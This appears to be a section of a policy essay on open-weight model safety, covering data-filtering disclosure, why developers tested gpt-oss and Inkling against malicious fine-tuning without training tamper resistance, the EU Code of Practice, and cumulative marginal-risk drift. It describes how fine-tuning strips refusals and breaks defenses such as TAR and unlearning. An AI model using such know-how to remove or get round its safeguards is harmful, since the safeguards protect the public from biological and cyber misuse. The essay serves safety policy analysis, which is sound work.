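The same concern applies to dangerous abilities that emerge from harmless data. A classifier can only remove documents that look dangerous, so a model may still combine facts from many documents that don't. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with filtering images and multilingual text.

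### What developers disclose about their filters

Many leading developers filter their data for safety, but outsiders know very little about the filters. O'Brien and colleagues looked at documents in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content. None of the documents gave precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it checked that the filter had worked.

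Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything" about their training data. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. Most academic and nonprofit groups lack the money that companies have to run data-filtering experiments at full scale.

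OpenAI has disclosed more about gpt-oss than most developers do about their models. It named the filter, gave the approximate size of the cut to its biology data, and published a result unfavorable to its own method, but it didn't say how many documents the filter removed or what they covered.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the list of documents their filter removed, which is reasonable because such a list could help an attacker. They did publish the filter's code, the share of documents it removed, and the finished models, so other researchers can attack the models and check the results.

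## Why developers measured tampering rather than training against it

None of the developers covered here has published a reason for not using tamper-resistant training on its open-weight models. OpenAI and Thinking Machines explained why they attacked their own models, but most developers reported neither attacks nor defenses. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a fine-tuning attack before release.

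### What OpenAI has written

OpenAI says it ran its tests because earlier developers had assessed their releases in a flawed way. Google and Meta had estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues call this useful but point out that it covers only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

At the end of the paper, they write that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold if AI keeps improving at a similar pace. Safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as "methods to prevent users from tuning the model towards certain tasks". They cite four examples, including self-destructing models and TAR, and also call for investment in society's defenses against biological and cyber threats.

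OpenAI's researchers therefore knew about trained resistance and expected to need something like it. They also cite the paper in which Qi and colleagues broke TAR, but only as evidence that people can disable refusals. They don't explain why they used none of these methods on gpt-oss, so any explanation is at least partly inference.

| Possible reason | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Published defenses hadn't proved durable | Inferred, though developers have called related methods unproven |
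| A test answers the release question directly | Stated as a reason to test; inferred as a reason not to train resistance |
| Resistance costs ability and computing power | Inferred |
| Users want to customize models, and some developers sell customization | Inferred |
| Models below the threshold didn't seem to need resistance | Inferred from OpenAI's release decision and its call for new methods |
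| Safety frameworks and rules ask for evaluations | Inferred |

### Defenses that hadn't lasted

The simplest explanation for the earliest releases is that developers had almost no methods for training a model to resist tampering. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, shortly before the TAR paper appeared. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss a year later, outside researchers had broken the best-known defenses.

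The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own industry body, was also cautious. Two months before the gpt-oss release, it wrote that researchers were still studying how well data filtering and unlearning (training a finished model to lose specific knowledge) worked. It warned that people could get around both methods by supplying the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or while using the model.

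Thinking Machines came closest to giving its own reason. In 2026 it wrote that reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation or later training was "an active research question rather than an established solution", but it was describing the state of the research rather than explaining why it had left anything out of Inkling.

Poor durability is at most part of the explanation, because developers do ship safeguards that attackers can easily remove. Refusal training, for example, is still worthwhile because it stops careless users and people who don't know how to fine-tune a model. A developer could add weak tamper resistance for similar reasons if it had almost no drawbacks, so its weakness matters mainly because it does have drawbacks.

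### A test that answers the release question

A fine-tuning attack helps a developer decide whether to publish a finished model because it estimates how dangerous the model could become if someone else fine-tuned it. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with existing models, how much its scores could rise with stronger methods, and how easily other people could use those methods.

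Even if OpenAI had trained the model to resist tampering, it would still have had to attack the model to find out whether the resistance worked. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. It therefore makes sense to develop the test before the defense, and a developer with limited time could reasonably stop if the result is reassuring.

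This explains well why OpenAI tested gpt-oss against tampering. It is a less convincing reason not to train against tampering as well, since a low score on one attack doesn't rule out a better attack.

### Ability, computing power and money

Casper and colleagues report that methods that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning usually cause major losses in general knowledge and fluency. TAR, for example, lowered scores on a broad academic test by about ten points. A company that advertises its model's benchmark scores would find such a loss hard to accept, especially for a defense most customers would never notice.

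Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR into an 8-billion-parameter model on eight graphics cards. Suppose that had taken a full month, and that the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters. gpt-oss-120b is about 15 times as large, so the total would be

8 cards × 720 hours × 15 ≈ 86,000 hours

This estimate is about 4 percent of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI spent training the model. The real figure could be quite different, since nobody has published an attempt at this size, but computing power alone wouldn't obviously rule the method out.

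Developers also have weak financial incentives to train against tampering. Hedlin notes that some open-weight companies report difficulty raising money because the business looks less attractive when the weights are free. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) predicted that built-in protections might remain underused without better incentives, clearer norms or more support for safety research. These explanations come from outsiders, and no developer has published a comparison of the costs and benefits.

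### Customization

Many people choose open weights because they want to change the model. Hedlin lists this among the main attractions for businesses and researchers. Thinking Machines has a particularly clear interest in letting people do so, since it sells a fine-tuning service and describes Inkling as a model anyone can "own, run, and customize".

In principle, tamper resistance would block only harmful training, but harmful and useful training are hard to separate, particularly in cybersecurity. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. An attacker could use much of the same training data. OpenAI also built its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by fine-tuning, so a defense that made fine-tuning difficult in general could make safety tools harder to build.

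This gives developers a strong reason to avoid broad restrictions, but a weaker reason to avoid a narrow defense covering, say, the most dangerous parts of virology. Few customers need to train a model on those, and a company could offer a separate version to vetted laboratories that do.

### Models below the threshold

OpenAI concluded that even its maliciously fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss stayed below its High capability threshold. If that was right, training the model to resist tampering would have protected against a level of harm that OpenAI already considered low enough for release. This explanation best fits OpenAI's own writing, because Wallace and colleagues connect the need for new methods to a future in which open models reach High.

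Thinking Machines, which judged Inkling against other open-weight models, likewise expects to need a different approach closer to the frontier.

This reasoning is weak because research takes time. OpenAI was already treating its hosted model ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology when it released gpt-oss. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, developers could have expected open-weight models to reach a similar level by about the middle of 2026. A developer that waits for its own model to cross the threshold before working on a defense will probably not have one ready.

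### What frameworks and European rules ask for

Companies' safety frameworks mostly sort models by what they can do, so a developer needs test scores to apply them. Meta's 2026 framework goes further and calls for testing fine-tuned models and how well safeguards withstand fine-tuning. A developer can still satisfy much of a framework like this by measuring risk carefully and finding it low.

The main public rules on the subject are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most advanced models on the EU market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it make detailed commitments about testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that open-weight developers get some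 relief from documentation duties only for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most advanced models).

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text online. These parts are the most relevant to tampering:

| What signatories commit to | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|
| Match the methods that relevant attackers could use to bring out a model's abilities | A test without fine-tuning would probably be too weak |
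| Include versions with few or no safeguards when assessing a model's risk | The developer has to consider a helpful-only copy |
| Use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model | Refusals alone would be hard to defend if safety depended on them |
| Leave a safety margin for safeguards that people may get around or switch off | The margin should be wider once anyone can change the weights |
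| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risk is unacceptable | The developer can't recall downloaded copies |

The code therefore requires more than evaluation. If a model is acceptably safe only because of its safeguards, those safeguards have to withstand fine-tuning. But a developer could plausibly comply by showing that the model would be safe enough without them, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The code's examples of safeguards include data filtering, refusal training and staged access, but not training a model to resist tampering.

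The code probably had little influence on OpenAI's choice. The underlying EU rules took effect on August 2, 2025, days before the gpt-oss release, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin a year later. OpenAI had its own framework and had already done the tests. The rules are a more plausible influence on later releases, although that is also an inference.

### The case for marginal risk

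The code also contains some marginal-risk reasoning. Signatories must normally protect a model's weights from theft, but they are exempt if the model is less capable than one that people can already download. Protecting the weaker model would achieve little, because a thief could use the better one.

The same argument applies to publishing weights. If a new model is no more useful to attackers than an existing one, withholding it deprives everyone else of its benefits without reducing what attackers can do. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds very little risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They also point out that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

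The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) made a similar argument about the first draft of the EU code. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added significantly to cyber or weapons risks compared with existing technology, so it thought developers would do better to spend their limited resources on more concrete harms. The evidence on dangerous capabilities has changed a lot since then, but developers still can't study every risk equally well, and they should concentrate on those their decisions can affect.

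OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because, according to Wallace and colleagues, it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights.

That reason can also support the opposite conclusion, because a release that can't be taken back permanently raises the baseline against which other developers compare their own models.

### Two points at a time

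Suppose the best open-weight model scores 71 on a test of dangerous biology, and experts have set a fixed danger threshold of 80. Developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best one already available. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last.

| Release | Best open model beforehand | New model | Marginal increase | Total increase |
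|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71 | 73 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 73 | 75 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 75 | 77 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 77 | 79 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 79 | 81 | 2 | 10 |

After *n* releases, the best score is 71 + 2*n*. It passes 80 at the fifth release, although every developer has followed the rule and truthfully reported a small increase. The fifth developer can argue that its model is barely more dangerous than the previous one.

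Imprecise tests make this problem worse. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their confidence intervals are several percentage points wide. With intervals that wide, all five developers might report no statistically significant increase, even though the ten-point difference between the original model and the last one would be much easier to detect. Small steps like these are realistic, since the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points in SecureBio's tests.

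Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large jump. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and reconsider their thresholds for release.

One remedy is to keep the fixed threshold, which would block the fifth release. Another is to compare every model with the same starting point. If developers allowed scores to rise at most five points above the original 71, they would stop at the third release, before any model reached the threshold.

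The EU code partially protects against this kind of drift. Signatories can do less work on a model that is about as safe as an earlier reference model, and can ignore minor capability increases that don't materially increase the risk. But the reference model must either predate the code or have been fully assessed, so a developer can't make a series of small changes and use each new model as the reference for the next without fully assessing it.

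### What one developer can prevent

Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that if the fifth developer withholds its model and a competitor publishes one that scores 81 a month later, the public gets such a model only a month later than it otherwise would have. Özcan and colleagues describe a real case from 2025, in which Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an R1 update that scored better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but the companies were clearly applying different standards.

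This reply shows that a fixed threshold works much better when developers share it, but it doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. A month's delay could also help if defenders used it to fix vulnerable software, though it would do much less for biological defenses, which take longer to build.

There can be good reasons to move the threshold too. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of capability depends partly on how well society can withstand misuse. For example, if companies that make DNA got better at screening for suspicious orders, a model that was too dangerous last year might become acceptable. The release of another dangerous model isn't reassuring in the same way.

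### The case for investing anyway

Shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that companies committed to open weights should treat research on built-in safeguards as part of that commitment. Their examples were TAR, unlearning and Deep-Lock, a method that would encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it. They described all three as early-stage and technically demanding.

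Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to improve existing methods. Developers could run resistance training for much longer, or start it during pretraining. They could train against a wider range of attacks, since most current methods prepare a model for only a few. They could also study models that never learned a dangerous subject and try to reproduce that ignorance in a model that did. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge there may be fundamental limits to what training after pretraining can remove.

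In a 2026 framework that the developer Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues treat tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem. They also call for developers to test safeguards against fine-tuning and other changes, such as pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging two models. They are more optimistic about filtering pretraining data, which they consider one of the most durable defenses, though not sufficient by itself.

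The best argument for these proposals is that developers can run experiments that academics can't. Outside tests of trained resistance have mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A company that already trains models with hundreds of billions of parameters could test whether the methods work better at that size and build them in from the start.

Critics can reply that the money might do more good elsewhere. Data filtering has performed better in independent experiments, and stronger defenses against cyberattacks and disease would help no matter whose model an attacker used. A weak defense could also do harm if it led a developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Tse and colleagues warn that poor tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

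These are good reasons not to rely on trained resistance yet, but developers can still study it. For example, a developer could take a model that had already passed a worst-case test without any special defense, train a second version to resist tampering, and publish both for outsiders to attack. If the defense failed, the developer would learn from the failure without having released a model it considered too dangerous.

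Public money could help with the weak financial incentives. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars in total to pay developers for open-weight models that meet performance and safety standards. He also wants American researchers to develop safeguards that people can't easily remove. Combining the two ideas would give companies a direct reason to work on tamper resistance, provided the government paid only for defenses that had survived independent attacks.

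### When the test comes back bad

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both judged their results good enough for release, so neither has shown publicly what it would do after a bad result. The main options for a developer that only measures tampering would be to withhold the weights, stage access to the model, or remove the dangerous capability.

Withholding the weights is the most reliable option because no one has to trust a safeguard built into them. The developer can still sell access through an API with monitoring and filters. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending an open-weight release whenever a model crosses a red line. But a company that has promised open weights, or depends on them to attract users, will be under pressure to interpret the test more favorably.

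Staged access lets a developer learn more before making an irreversible decision. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group of API users, then opening the service to the public with monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Defenders could get early access to find and fix weaknesses. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

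A hosted fine-tuning service can be an intermediate step between offering an ordinary API and releasing the weights. Users train the model on their own data while the developer watches for misuse and can cut them off. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using the service to test a model before an open release probably wouldn't want to restrict the training data, because it would be trying to see how people might misuse the downloaded model.

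Developers could also delay full release for longer in other ways. Özcan and colleagues suggest limiting downloads to verified researchers, as some medical databases do, although one leaked copy could defeat the restriction. A developer could also keep part of the model on its own server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, at least in small models, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. Running a model in encrypted form is even further from practical use, because current systems can handle tens of millions of parameters and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

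Staging a release helps if the developer finds a problem it can fix or if society's defenses improve in the meantime. Otherwise, the weights will be as dangerous at the end of the process as they were at the beginning.

The remaining option is to remove the dangerous capability and run the test again. Unlearning is the quickest way to try this, but Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid it. Filtering the pretraining data is more durable, but it can't be applied to a finished model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

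A cheaper possibility is to train selected capabilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published model. Tse and colleagues describe research on this method, which researchers have shown to work only at small scale. If it worked on large models, a developer could keep the complete version on its own servers and publish a version without those modules, without training two models.
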